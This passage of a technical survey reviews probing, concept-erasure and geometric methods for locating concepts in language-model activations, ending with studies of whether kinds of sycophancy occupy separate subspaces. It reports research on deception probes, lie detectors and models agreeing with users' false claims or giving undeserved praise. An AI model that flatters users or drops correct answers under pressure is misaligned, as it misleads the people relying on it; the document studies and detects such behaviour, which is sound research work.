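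Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, show how far the two can diverge. They studied how four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters represent the language of a prompt. From 7,500 mathematics problems in eleven languages, they computed each language's mean activation and took the ten-dimensional subspace that contains the differences between these means. They then removed this subspace from the activations for 250 other problems in the same languages.

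| Model | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 100.0% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 100.0% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 100.0% |

Guessing identifies the language about 9% of the time. Frozen probes lost most of their accuracy in three of the four models, while refitted probes identified the language every time. With a second estimator, refitted probes stayed above 99.7% accuracy even after the removal of 100 dimensions.

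The LEACE theorem helps to explain this. Ten dimensions can hold every difference between eleven means, so removing the subspace makes the language means equal on the problems used to estimate it, and no linear probe could identify the language there better than a constant guess. As with HuBERT's speakers, the subspace did not generalise. The language means differed in further directions on the new problems, so the refitted probes succeeded.

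The frozen probe's failure does not even show that the removed directions are specific to language, because a frozen probe fails whenever an edit disturbs the directions it uses. Punglia and colleagues also removed the ten directions of greatest variance, which they found without language labels, and this reduced frozen accuracy to between 19% and 36% in the same three models. Removing ten random directions had no effect.

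Punglia and colleagues also edited Qwen2.5 while it solved the problems, suppressing the language subspace in the middle layers and amplifying it in the later ones. Earlier work had proposed this as a way to improve reasoning in less common languages. The most accurate of 37 configurations raised the share of correct answers from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of answers in the question's language fell from 99.8% to 80.6%. The share that met both conditions fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. An edit along a single direction raised this joint score slightly, to 64.2%, but the researchers chose that edit on the same problems they used to score it. Switching only the worked examples and the answer cue in the prompt to English raised accuracy by a similar amount and reduced the share of answers in the question's language even more. The extra correct answers are therefore poor evidence that the edit separated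 the model's reasoning from language.

### Has the probe found the concept or something else?

All these measures assume that a probe's accuracy reflects what the model represents, but a probe can also do well by learning the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by giving every word a random part of speech, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it occurs. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

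Hewitt and Liang trained probes on activations from ELMo, a language model from before the transformer era. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores selectivity, a word that has a different meaning in work on steering. The linear probe's gap was 26.0 points and the network's was only 4.5, so the network could have scored almost as well without any grammatical information. Its high score is therefore much weaker evidence than the linear probe's that the activations encode parts of speech.

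*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that success on a control task's random labels need not come from the probe, because the model's activations carry the identity of each word. In its experiments, the method that other tests had rated least able to learn a task by itself still scored 74.5% on the random labels. A small gap between accuracy on the real task and on the random labels is therefore a reason to doubt the evidence, but it doesn't show which part of the system did the memorising.

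Probes for behaviours seldom have a single word to memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control to probes that predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. Probes with the real labels outperformed those with shuffled labels in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

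Random subspaces are another baseline. In HuBERT, a subspace of random directions retained 57.9% accuracy for phones, so the 82.6% that LEACE retains is less impressive than a comparison with guessing would suggest. BERT fine-tuned on professions had so much profession information that a random subspace retained all of it. *LEACE* uses the same control for removal. Erasing parts of speech from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random subspaces with the same number of dimensions left the loss at 0.69, so the increase came from the particular directions erased rather than the loss of dimensions.

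### Correlated cues

None of these controls can detect that a probe has learned something real but different from the label. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes to detect when Gemma 3 models had been told to answer falsely. AUROC was at least 0.998 at every model size. But in 29 to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model answered correctly despite the instruction, and the probes scored these examples just as highly as the real falsehoods. The simplest explanation is that the probes had learned to recognise the prompt. They could also be detecting an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, and this dataset cannot distinguish between these explanations.

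One remedy is to place true and false answers after the same prompt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested existing lie probes on models playing characters such as flat-earthers and conspiracy theorists. One probe, which relies on the follow-up question "Did you lie?", reached an AUROC of 0.901 on Llama 3.3 70B when true answers followed a neutral prompt and false ones followed the character's prompt. Its AUROC fell to 0.328 when both followed the character's prompt, meaning that it usually ranked the false answers as more honest than the true ones.

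Von Klinski and colleagues checked what the probes were tracking with tests in which truth conflicts with some other property. In one, the user asks for the answer in square brackets, but the correct answer is in round brackets and the wrong one is in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they were mostly tracking whether the answer followed the instruction. The researchers then trained a new probe on data that included instructions to answer falsely, labelling each answer by its truth. It scored 1.0 on this test and 0.976 on the characters with a shared prompt. This is good evidence that the training data had been at fault, but conflict tests can't cover every cue a probe might use. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three conflict tests but only 0.171 on the characters.

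Researchers can also control for wording. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) generates pairs of examples with matching sentence structure, so that the phrasing is less predictive of the label, although it checked the match only on samples. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compares classifiers that see only the text with probes that predict what kind of capability a request calls for. The test includes 220 requests whose wording disguises the category. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the disguised category 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for the two strongest text classifiers. The activations therefore contained information that those classifiers could not get from the words.

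Datasets from another source are a more demanding test because they change many cues at once. Kumar applied the probes for instructed falsehoods to a benchmark in which models contradict their own beliefs, and AUROC ranged from 0.147 to 0.753. Smaller changes can also hurt performance. When the 27-billion-parameter model had to answer in styles such as those of a pirate, a child or a robot, mean AUROC fell to 0.485. After Kumar added four of these styles to the training data, mean AUROC was 0.983 on four new styles, so much of the weakness came from the narrow training examples. Restricting the probe's input may also improve transfer. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), probes given only a few directions derived from harmful personas transferred better between deception and sycophancy datasets than probes given the full activations.

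A probe with no such flaw may still rely on a subspace that many concepts share. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) looked for numerical concepts, such as the units digit of an answer, in three models doing arithmetic. Probes succeeded in 89% of 1,620 cases, and the median subspace had nine dimensions. But most pairs of these subspaces were more closely aligned than expected by chance, partly because the concepts depend on the same digits.

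### How many dimensions does a concept need?

Researchers test compactness by restricting the probe to d dimensions, plotting its accuracy against d, and finding where the curve levels off. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, did this for 45 parts of speech. For each d, they trained a projection to d dimensions together with a small neural network that predicts the part of speech from the projected representation. They took the smallest d whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the best.

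In BERT, whose activations have 768 dimensions, this took between 4 and 10 dimensions, depending on the layer. Random labels for each word usually needed 128 or 256, so low dimensionality is a property of the grammatical concept, not of everything a probe can learn from BERT. The few dimensions did not line up with individual coordinates. When Hernandez and Andreas kept a subset of the original coordinates instead, they needed more than half of them. They measured only what the subspace retained, so their curves cannot rule out further copies of the concept elsewhere in the activation.

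The result also depends on how one chooses the d dimensions. Kumar plotted AUROC for instructed falsehoods against the number of principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. One component gave 0.61 to 0.80 depending on the model, five gave 0.91 to 0.99, and fifty gave at least 0.99. This is weak evidence for Kumar's conclusion that deception does not lie along a single direction, because the direction of greatest variance need not be the one that best separates lies from honest answers. A linear probe for a yes/no concept scores every example along one direction, given by its weights, and Kumar's full probes reached at least 0.998 on this dataset. The probes' failure to transfer between kinds of deception is better evidence that more than one direction is involved.

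Plotting all four measures shows the drawbacks of a larger subspace. Naowarat and colleagues made this plot for speaker information in HuBERT, using LEACE and a larger sample of 1,172 people to estimate the subspace.

| Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
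| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |
| *Best case* | 80.0 | 2.7 | 92.1 | 12.2 |

With 40 dimensions, the subspace contains little information about phones but misses much of what identifies a speaker. With 500, it contains nearly all the speaker information, but a probe trained on it also identifies the phone about 70% of the time. Interference rises much more slowly than purity falls, because HuBERT encodes phones so redundantly that they can still be identified after most of its dimensions are removed.

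## What can the shape of the activations show without a probe?

Retention and leakage depend partly on the probe a researcher trains. Geometric measures avoid this because they are computed directly from the activations, although most still need examples labelled by behaviour. *Beyond External Monitors* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses five of them to check whether a training method has separated a model's behaviours. Effective rank and coding rate measure how compact the activations for one behaviour are. Distance, angle and Hausdorff distance measure how far apart the activations for different behaviours are.

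### How compact is one behaviour?

Suppose we collect the activations of many flattering answers and find their principal components. Each component has a variance, and dividing by the total variance gives its share pᵢ. The list of shares is the spectrum, and the effective rank is the exponential of its entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

A spectrum of (0.5, 0.5) has an effective rank of 2, because the activations spread equally in two directions. A spectrum of (0.97, 0.03) has an effective rank of about 1.14, so these activations lie almost on a line.

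*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses this version, but *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) calculates the shares from singular values. These are proportional to the square roots of the variances when the activations have a mean of zero. Using singular values would raise the second result from 1.14 to about 1.5, so effective ranks can only be compared if they are calculated the same way.

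Doubling every activation leaves the effective rank unchanged. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) therefore combines effective rank with the average cosine between activations to distinguish a real collapse into few dimensions from a change of scale. But the effective rank doesn't show which directions the activations use. If two behaviours each have an effective rank of 2, their activations may lie in the same plane or in perpendicular planes. If they have the same mean and equal variances, the pooled activations have an effective rank of 2 when the planes are the same and 4 when they are perpendicular.

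The coding rate estimates how many bits per example it takes to record the activations to within an error ε. Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, give the formula for m activations of d numbers, stored as the columns of Z:

R = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/mε²) ZZᵀ)

With d = 2 and ε² = 0.5, activations with an average squared length of 1 have a rate of 1.58 bits if their spectrum is (0.5, 0.5) and 1.23 bits if it is (0.97, 0.03). Doubling the length of the activations in the second set raises its rate to 2.31 bits, so it looks less compact than the first even though its spectrum is narrower. Yu and colleagues avoid this by normalising the activations before comparing them.

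They also train networks to maximise the difference between the coding rate of all the examples together and the average rate within each class. In the same example, this difference is 0.42 bits if two equally common behaviours lie on perpendicular lines. It is 0 if they share a line, even if all honest answers lie at +1 and all deceptive ones at −1, where a probe would separate them perfectly. This is because flipping an activation's sign does not change ZZᵀ.

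Compactness poorly predicts probe accuracy in real models too. Chen and colleagues compared five training losses for separating behaviours. A linear probe reached 67.9% accuracy with the loss that produced the lowest effective rank (8) and 80.3%, the best of the five, with the loss that produced the highest (122).

### How far apart are two behaviours?

The simplest measure is the distance between the two class means, ‖μ_A − μ_B‖. It ignores how the examples are spread around the means. If behaviour A's activations are split evenly between −5 and 5 on a line and behaviour B's all lie at 0, the distance is 0 even though the two behaviours share no points.

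The Hausdorff distance uses the whole sets. For each activation in either set, we find the nearest one in the other set, and then take the largest of these distances:

H(A, B) = max(max_a min_b ‖a − b‖, max_b min_a ‖a − b‖)

In the example, the Hausdorff distance is 5. Its weakness is that a single unusual activation can determine the result. If A's activations lie at 0, 1 and 2 and B's lie at 0, 1, 2 and 10, the distance is 8, even though three of B's four points match A's.

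Both distances also depend on how large a model's activations are. The table gives Chen and colleagues' measurements from before they applied their training, and how accurately linear probes sorted answers into five kinds of risk and a safe class.

| Model | Distance | Hausdorff distance | Angle | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.1 | 9.9 | 29.5° | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 161.3 | 64.5 | 68.9° | 77.4% |
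| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 24.5° | 75.0% |

The behaviours are 27 times as far apart in Qwen as in Mistral, but the probe is only 2.4 percentage points more accurate on Qwen. To compare models, one should at least divide each distance by the typical distance within a behaviour. The same applies when comparing one model before and after training, since training can change the length of its activations.

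The angle between two class means depends on any offset that all activations share, though not on their scale. For example, means at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90 degrees apart. If we add (10, 10) to every activation, the angle shrinks to about 5 degrees, while the distance between the means stays the same. The small angles in Llama and Mistral may therefore reflect a large shared offset rather than similar behaviours.

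Subtracting the overall mean removes the offset but doesn't always help. With two classes of equal size, it always leaves the class means 180 degrees apart. Subtracting the mean of matched examples without the behaviour is safer, and the angle is then between two difference-in-means directions.

### Large coordinates and narrow prompts

In some models, a few activation coordinates have very large values. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest value in Qwen2.5-1.5B was around 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. At layers with such values, one or two components explained 50 to 90% of the variance, whereas models without such values needed hundreds. Distances, cosines and effective ranks at these layers may mostly reflect the large coordinates.

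Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, trace much of this effect to the first token of a text. They prove that if the squared length of that token's activation vector is c times the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, the largest component has a share of at least c/(c + 1). If one of 100 tokens has a vector 1,000 times as long as each of the others, that share is at least 99.99%. In Llama 3 8B, the entropy of the spectrum fell to 0.02 bits, but it stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits when the researchers removed the MLP update that lengthens the first token's vector. Leaving out the first token is therefore a sensible precaution, though punctuation and other special tokens can have huge values too.

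A low effective rank may also come from the prompts. The activations for forty flattering answers to similar arithmetic problems will look compact because the conversations are alike, and the effective rank cannot exceed the number of examples. Measuring answers without flattery to the same prompts is a useful control. If their activations are just as compact, the low rank is not evidence about flattery.

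### Principal angles and subspace overlap

When each behaviour occupies a subspace with several dimensions, comparing two behaviours takes several angles. The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of matrices B₁ and B₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the first and second subspaces respectively, the singular values of B₁ᵀB₂ are the cosines of the principal angles.

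Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, summarise the angles as a subspace overlap, where k is the dimension of the smaller subspace:

overlap = (1/k) Σ cos² θᵢ

A floor and a wall share one axis and are otherwise perpendicular. Their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees, so their overlap is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Two planes with both angles at 45 degrees also have an overlap of 0.5, although they share no direction. The angles are therefore worth reporting alongside the overlap. A line inside a plane has an overlap of 1 with it, even though the plane contains another direction. Overlap is the same whichever subspace comes first, so it cannot capture asymmetries like the one probes found between gender and profession in BERT.

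Two random planes in 4,096 dimensions have an expected overlap of 2/4096, or about 0.0005. Sharma and colleagues measured 0.0005 to 0.0008 for random planes in three models, and overlaps hundreds of times higher between categories of refusal. But an overlap far above chance can still be small. At an overlap of 0.05, a hundred times the chance level, if the two principal angles between the planes were equal, each would be 77 degrees. A step of length 1 in one plane would then move an activation by 0.22 within the other.

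Random planes are also a weak baseline. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the main components of two unrelated sets of examples may well overlap. A stricter comparison would use subspaces estimated in the same way for unrelated concepts.

The overlap between two behaviours also depends on how their subspaces are found. Sharma and colleagues use pairs of prompts, one that elicits a behaviour and one that suppresses it, and subtract the second activation from the first. They then subtract the mean of these differences, which is the difference-in-means direction, and keep the components with the most variance. The resulting subspace contains the directions in which the differences vary most from pair to pair, so two behaviours with the same difference-in-means direction could still have a low overlap.

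### Comparing spread as well as position

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, published in September 2026, use measures that take the spread of activations into account. The first is a separability ratio, the average cosine distance between two classes divided by the average within them, so 1 means no separation. The second compares the classes' covariance matrices, Σ₁ and Σ₂, which describe how the activations spread around their means:

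F = ‖Σ₁ − Σ₂‖ / ½(‖Σ₁‖ + ‖Σ₂‖)

F is 0 when the two classes have the same spread. To test whether a value could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the labels 1,000 times and recalculated F each time. They used 100 sentences per class and averaged the final layer's activations over each sentence. The table gives results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and then for BERT.

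| Pair | Separability ratio | F | p-value for F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.41 / 1.49 | 1.24 / 1.27 | both below 0.001 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.36 / 1.51 | 1.27 / 1.20 | both below 0.001 |
| Hateful and other election tweets | 1.01 / 1.01 | 0.42 / 0.49 | 0.025 / 0.130 |

Ponde and colleagues conclude that separation declines as the distinction becomes less clear to people. The results for tweets fit this conclusion, but BERT separates the two branches of computer science slightly better than it separates computer science from Shakespeare.

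A third measure compares histograms of each coordinate's values in the two classes. By this measure, the hateful and other tweets were closer than any other pair among the six categories. Unlike the separability ratio and F, it depends on the choice of axes, and it ignores correlations between coordinates.

The model may still represent hate speech when the ratio is near 1. Suppose two classes vary equally in all 2,880 dimensions of GPT-OSS-20B's activations, and their means are four standard deviations apart in just one. A linear probe could classify about 98% of examples correctly, but Euclidean distances between the classes would be only about 0.1% larger than those within them, because the other 2,879 dimensions account for almost all of the distance. Ponde and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may still succeed where their measures show no separation, but they didn't train one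 to check.

### Finding subspaces without labels

Huang and Hahn look for a way to divide the whole activation space without using labels, rather than comparing subspaces for chosen concepts. For their method, neighbour distance minimisation, they assume that real models, like their toy network, group mutually exclusive features into orthogonal subspaces.

Suppose three features lie in the horizontal plane of a three-dimensional space, two others lie on the vertical axis, and each activation combines at most one feature from each group. The activations fall on three lines when projected onto the horizontal plane, so each has close neighbours. Their neighbours are further away in a projection onto a vertical plane, because it mixes features from both groups and the activations spread out.

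The method rotates the activations with a matrix R and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks. Within each block s, it finds the nearest neighbour n* of every activation n, and it adjusts R to minimise the total distance:

min over R of (1/N) Σₛ Σₙ ‖ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ − ĥₙ*⁽ˢ⁾‖, with RᵀR = I

where ĥ = Rh. Close neighbours roughly indicate low entropy within a block. Since a rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole space, lowering the entropies of the separate blocks makes the blocks less dependent on each other.

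The method also has to find the size of the blocks. It starts with small blocks of equal size and regularly estimates the mutual information between them, which is how much knowing one block reduces uncertainty about another. It merges pairs whose mutual information is above a threshold and stops when no pair exceeds it. In the toy network with 12 dimensions, this produced two blocks of six, each representing almost only one feature group. In toy networks with 32 and 64 dimensions, the result was close to the true division but not exact.

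A real model has no true division to compare with, so Huang and Hahn used computations that earlier researchers had traced in GPT-2 Small. One of their five tests uses the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. They replaced one block at a time with the value it takes when the sentence says 1701 instead of 1732. Replacing one block of 64 dimensions lowered the probability of a valid year by 30 percentage points, while replacing any other block lowered it by at most 5.4.

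They summarised how concentrated these effects were with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if all blocks matter equally and close to 1 if only one matters. To avoid rewarding a single huge block, they also calculated it per dimension and per unit of variance. The averages over all five tests were:

| Method for choosing the blocks | Average Gini coefficient |
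|---|---|
| Neighbour distance minimisation | 0.71 |
| Clusters of sparse-autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| Principal components, two orderings | 0.38 and 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Original coordinates | 0.21 |

The 0.71 is somewhat inflated, because Huang and Hahn chose the best of 24 settings on these same tests. But 22 of the 24 settings scored above 0.56, so the advantage doesn't depend on that choice. In the model's fifth layer, they could match most of the eleven blocks to a kind of information, such as the previous token, the position in the text or the topic, but they found no clear interpretation for two.

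They then gave two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, a false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. When asked to complete the sentence a second time, a model can copy "Literature" or recall "Physics". Qwen copied about 60% of the time. Huang and Hahn replaced a block of 256 dimensions with its value from a prompt about an invented person, for whom there was nothing to recall, and Qwen then always copied. When the value came from a prompt where only the first name was invented, so that there was nothing to copy, Qwen's answers stayed the same. Replacing another block, with 64 dimensions, affected only copying. This is evidence that the two ways of answering rely partly on different subspaces, and that one can be changed without the other.

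The method may be less suited to behaviours such as flattery and refusal. Its blocks had at least 32 dimensions in GPT-2 and 64 in Qwen, while a concept may need only one or two. It may also merge concepts that usually occur together. Huang and Hahn expected this for a city's country and continent, and it could also happen to agreement and praise. They tested only models without post-training, so it is unknown whether an assistant's behaviours would end up in separate blocks.

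## Do different kinds of sycophancy have their own subspaces?

Vennemeyer and colleagues make the strongest case that different kinds of sycophancy have their own subspaces. They studied three behaviours in post-trained models: sycophantic agreement (agreeing with a false claim), genuine agreement (agreeing with a true one) and sycophantic praise (excessive praise). They found a different direction for each, and could steer each behaviour while the other two changed much less. Later studies divide sycophancy in other ways, and their results depend on the model and on whether the researchers measure activations before or after the answer.

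### Varying truth, agreement and praise

In arithmetic examples like 18 − 12, there are four cases, depending on whether the user's claim is true and whether the answer repeats it:

| | Answer repeats the claim | Answer differs from the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is false | Sycophantic agreement | Correct disagreement |
| Claim is true | Genuine agreement | Incorrect disagreement |

Praise varies separately from both. Some answers replace the praise with a control remark, such as "That's a passable question", so that the praise direction doesn't just indicate that the answer comments on the user. The user also claims to be a mathematics professor at the California Institute of Technology, so calling them brilliant for a subtraction is undeserved praise.

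Repeating a user's false claim is only sycophantic if the model would otherwise answer correctly, so the researchers first asked each question without stating a user belief. They kept a question only if the model assigned the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next most likely answer and also gave it in at least 80% of 50 sampled responses.

The nine datasets cover arithmetic, city locations, Spanish vocabulary, size comparisons, and general true and false claims. The five models come from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and GPT-OSS families and have 4 to 70 billion parameters. The answers follow templates, so the directions come from answers the model reads rather than writes.

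### How the directions diverge with depth

The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour at every layer. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and the two directions partly realigned in later layers. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer. In the middle layers, the directions detected the behaviours with an AUROC above 0.97.

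In Llama 3.3 70B, sycophantic and genuine agreement were easier to tell apart in later layers. In layers 5 to 20, only 58% of sycophantic agreements and 49% of genuine ones were classified correctly, although disagreement was almost always recognised. In layers 65 to 80, the figures for agreement rose to 93% and 94%.

These results hold at the end of the answer. At layer 30 of the same model, AUROC for arithmetic was 0.97 at the final token but 0.68 two tokens earlier. The directions learned from arithmetic and from general claims had a cosine similarity of 0.68 at the final token and −0.12 two tokens earlier. The separation is therefore good evidence about how a model represents a finished answer, but weaker evidence about how it comes to agree.

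### Removing one behaviour and steering another

For the removal test, Vennemeyer and colleagues combined each behaviour's directions from all the datasets into a subspace. They projected that subspace out of the activations and scored what was left along the original directions. Removing the praise subspace left both kinds of agreement detectable at every depth. Removing either kind of agreement weakened detection of the other in early layers but not in later ones. We would expect the early weakening from a cosine of 0.99.

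Removing a behaviour's own subspace lowered its AUROC to about chance. This half of the test is uninformative because the original direction lies inside the removed subspace, so every score along it becomes zero, apart from rounding. The test works like a frozen probe, and a refitted probe might still find the behaviour. The result is therefore evidence of low interference, but it doesn't measure leakage.

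For the steering test, the researchers added a direction at one layer at a time and measured the change in the target behaviour and the side effect, which is the larger of the changes in the other two behaviours. A layer counts as selective if the target changes by at least 3 percentage points and by at least three times the side effect, with any side effect below 1 point counted as 1. The selective fraction is the share of layers that pass.

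| Model | Steered behaviour | Target change (points) | Largest other change (points) | Selective fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 0.54 |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
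| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 0.63 |

The changes are averages over all layers. Every behaviour has some layers where steering is selective, but in most rows these layers are a minority. A favourable ratio can also come with a large side effect. Steering praise in Llama changed another behaviour by 7.9 points on average, more than steering sycophantic agreement changed sycophantic agreement itself.

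The praise figures also need some caution because of how the researchers measured praise. They made the model complete a sentence beginning "you are" and had a classifier judge the adjective. This shows that the vector changes how the model describes the user when it has to, but it doesn't show whether the vector changes how often the model flatters people in ordinary answers.

Steering had smaller effects on existing benchmarks. On questions from SycophancyEval that invite common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with users' false claims 49.8% of the time. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered this to 45.3%, and steering toward it raised it to 52.7%, while agreement with true claims stayed between 6.0% and 6.3%. The researchers didn't filter these questions by what the model knew, so it may sometimes have agreed because it didn't know the claim was false.

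SYCON-Bench tests whether a model gives way over a conversation of several turns. For this test, new directions were learned from the benchmark's own responses. Steering with the sycophantic agreement vector made Qwen3-30B give way 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine agreement vector. But the two vectors had almost the same effect on how many times the model changed its position, with increases of 0.14 for sycophantic agreement and 0.10 for genuine agreement.

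Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only three behaviours, mostly on synthetic data, and only with linear methods on the residual stream. Neither benchmark tests praise directly, so the main evidence about praise outside the synthetic examples is that steering agreement doesn't produce it.

### Two behaviours or two shared features?

Different directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement need not mean that the model has a separate mechanism for each. Suppose a layer represents only whether an answer agrees with the user, with a step **a**, and whether it is true, with a step **t** at right angles to **a**. When the claim is false, going from disagreement to agreement adds agreement and removes truth, which gives **a** − **t**. When the claim is true, it adds both, which gives **a** + **t**. The cosine between these two directions is

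cos = (|a|² − |t|²) / (|a|² + |t|²)

The cosine is 0.99 if **t** is 7% as long as **a**, and 0.07 if **t** is 93% as long. The two behaviours could therefore go from nearly identical to nearly orthogonal just because truth becomes more prominent in the middle layers.

Steering could also look selective. Adding **a** − **t** pushes the model towards both agreement and a false answer. These are the same when the user's claim is false but conflict when it is true, so genuine agreement might hardly change.

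Some evidence goes against the simplest version of this account. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compares directions for sycophancy and truthfulness in attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention layer. The mean cosine between the two directions was −0.22, whereas **a** − **t** would have a cosine of about −0.7 with **t** if **a** and **t** were nearly equal in length. The comparison is rough because the paper's directions come from probes rather than differences in means. Praise is more clearly separate, since neither agreement nor truth would produce it.

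### Do factual and opinion sycophancy transfer?

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, further divide sycophantic agreement into factual sycophancy, where a model drops its correction of a false claim, and opinion sycophancy, where it gives up a neutral position and endorses the user's view. They borrow a test from cognitive science called double dissociation, in which two processes count as distinct if each can be impaired while the other stays intact.

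Each conversation starts with a user's claim and an objection from the assistant. The user then pushes back with a phrase such as "No, that's false", and the model under study writes the next reply. GPT-5 labelled the replies, and a human annotator agreed with 88% of the labels in a sample of 100. For each model and subtype, the researchers kept 500 conversations with sycophantic replies and 500 without, and extracted the activations at the end of the reply.

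They then tested whether probes and steering vectors made for one subtype worked on the other.

| Test | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual probe: AUROC on factual / opinion | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.61 |
| Opinion probe: AUROC on opinion / factual | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.70 |
| Change in factual sycophancy with factual / opinion vector | 68 / 64 points | 22 / 11 points |
| Change in opinion sycophancy with opinion / factual vector | 80 / 82 points | 59 / 19 points |
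| Cosine between the two vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |

Gemma seems to represent the two subtypes in much the same way, while Llama represents them more separately. Sharma and colleagues also found less overlap between opinions and factual subjects than between one factual subject and another, such as mathematics and science.

Wording could explain part of the transfer in Gemma. A classifier given only the text of the replies reached an AUROC of 0.97 on factual sycophancy and 0.91 on opinion sycophancy, almost as high as the probes. In the published examples, Gemma concedes in similar words on both ("You are absolutely right to challenge me" and "You're right to push back"). The activation at the end of the reply may largely reflect such phrases. For Llama, the text classifier scored lower, at 0.88 and 0.84, so the Llama probes probably detected more than wording. Settling the question would also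 require testing whether the text classifiers transfer between subtypes.

Both subtypes may be readable from a single direction even when probes transfer poorly between them. Baez and colleagues trained one probe on a mixture of the two, and in Llama it reached 0.92 on both, as good as the specialised probes. The specialised probes had evidently learned directions that suited their own training examples.

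The researchers also compared one vector made from both subtypes with two vectors whose strengths they could set separately. In Llama, the single vector reduced factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% before too many replies became unclassifiable. With two vectors, the lowest rates were 9% for factual sycophancy and 7% for opinion sycophancy. Two adjustable strengths allow many more combinations, so some improvement is unsurprising, but the larger gain for opinions fits the evidence that Llama separates the subtypes.

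### The kind of pressure and the moment of measurement

Sycophantic agreement may also divide according to how the user applies pressure. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly until a user suggested a wrong answer. They replaced one attention head's output at a time with that head's output on the same question without the suggestion, and measured how far this restored the correct answer.

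Some attention heads in the first 17 layers mattered when the user stated an opinion, but not when the researchers swapped the letters of the answer options. Heads in later layers mattered in both cases, and carried whichever answer the model was about to give. The model therefore uses separate heads to process the user's opinion, but the same later heads to produce sycophantic and correct answers.

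Eight of the ten most important early heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer instead of naming it, or stated it only after the model had answered. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", four of the ten were the same. Several of the other heads encoded the model's original answer, apparently to suppress it. This is good evidence that the model processes a suggested answer and an expression of doubt partly differently. But every suggested answer was wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether the same early heads also produce genuine agreement.

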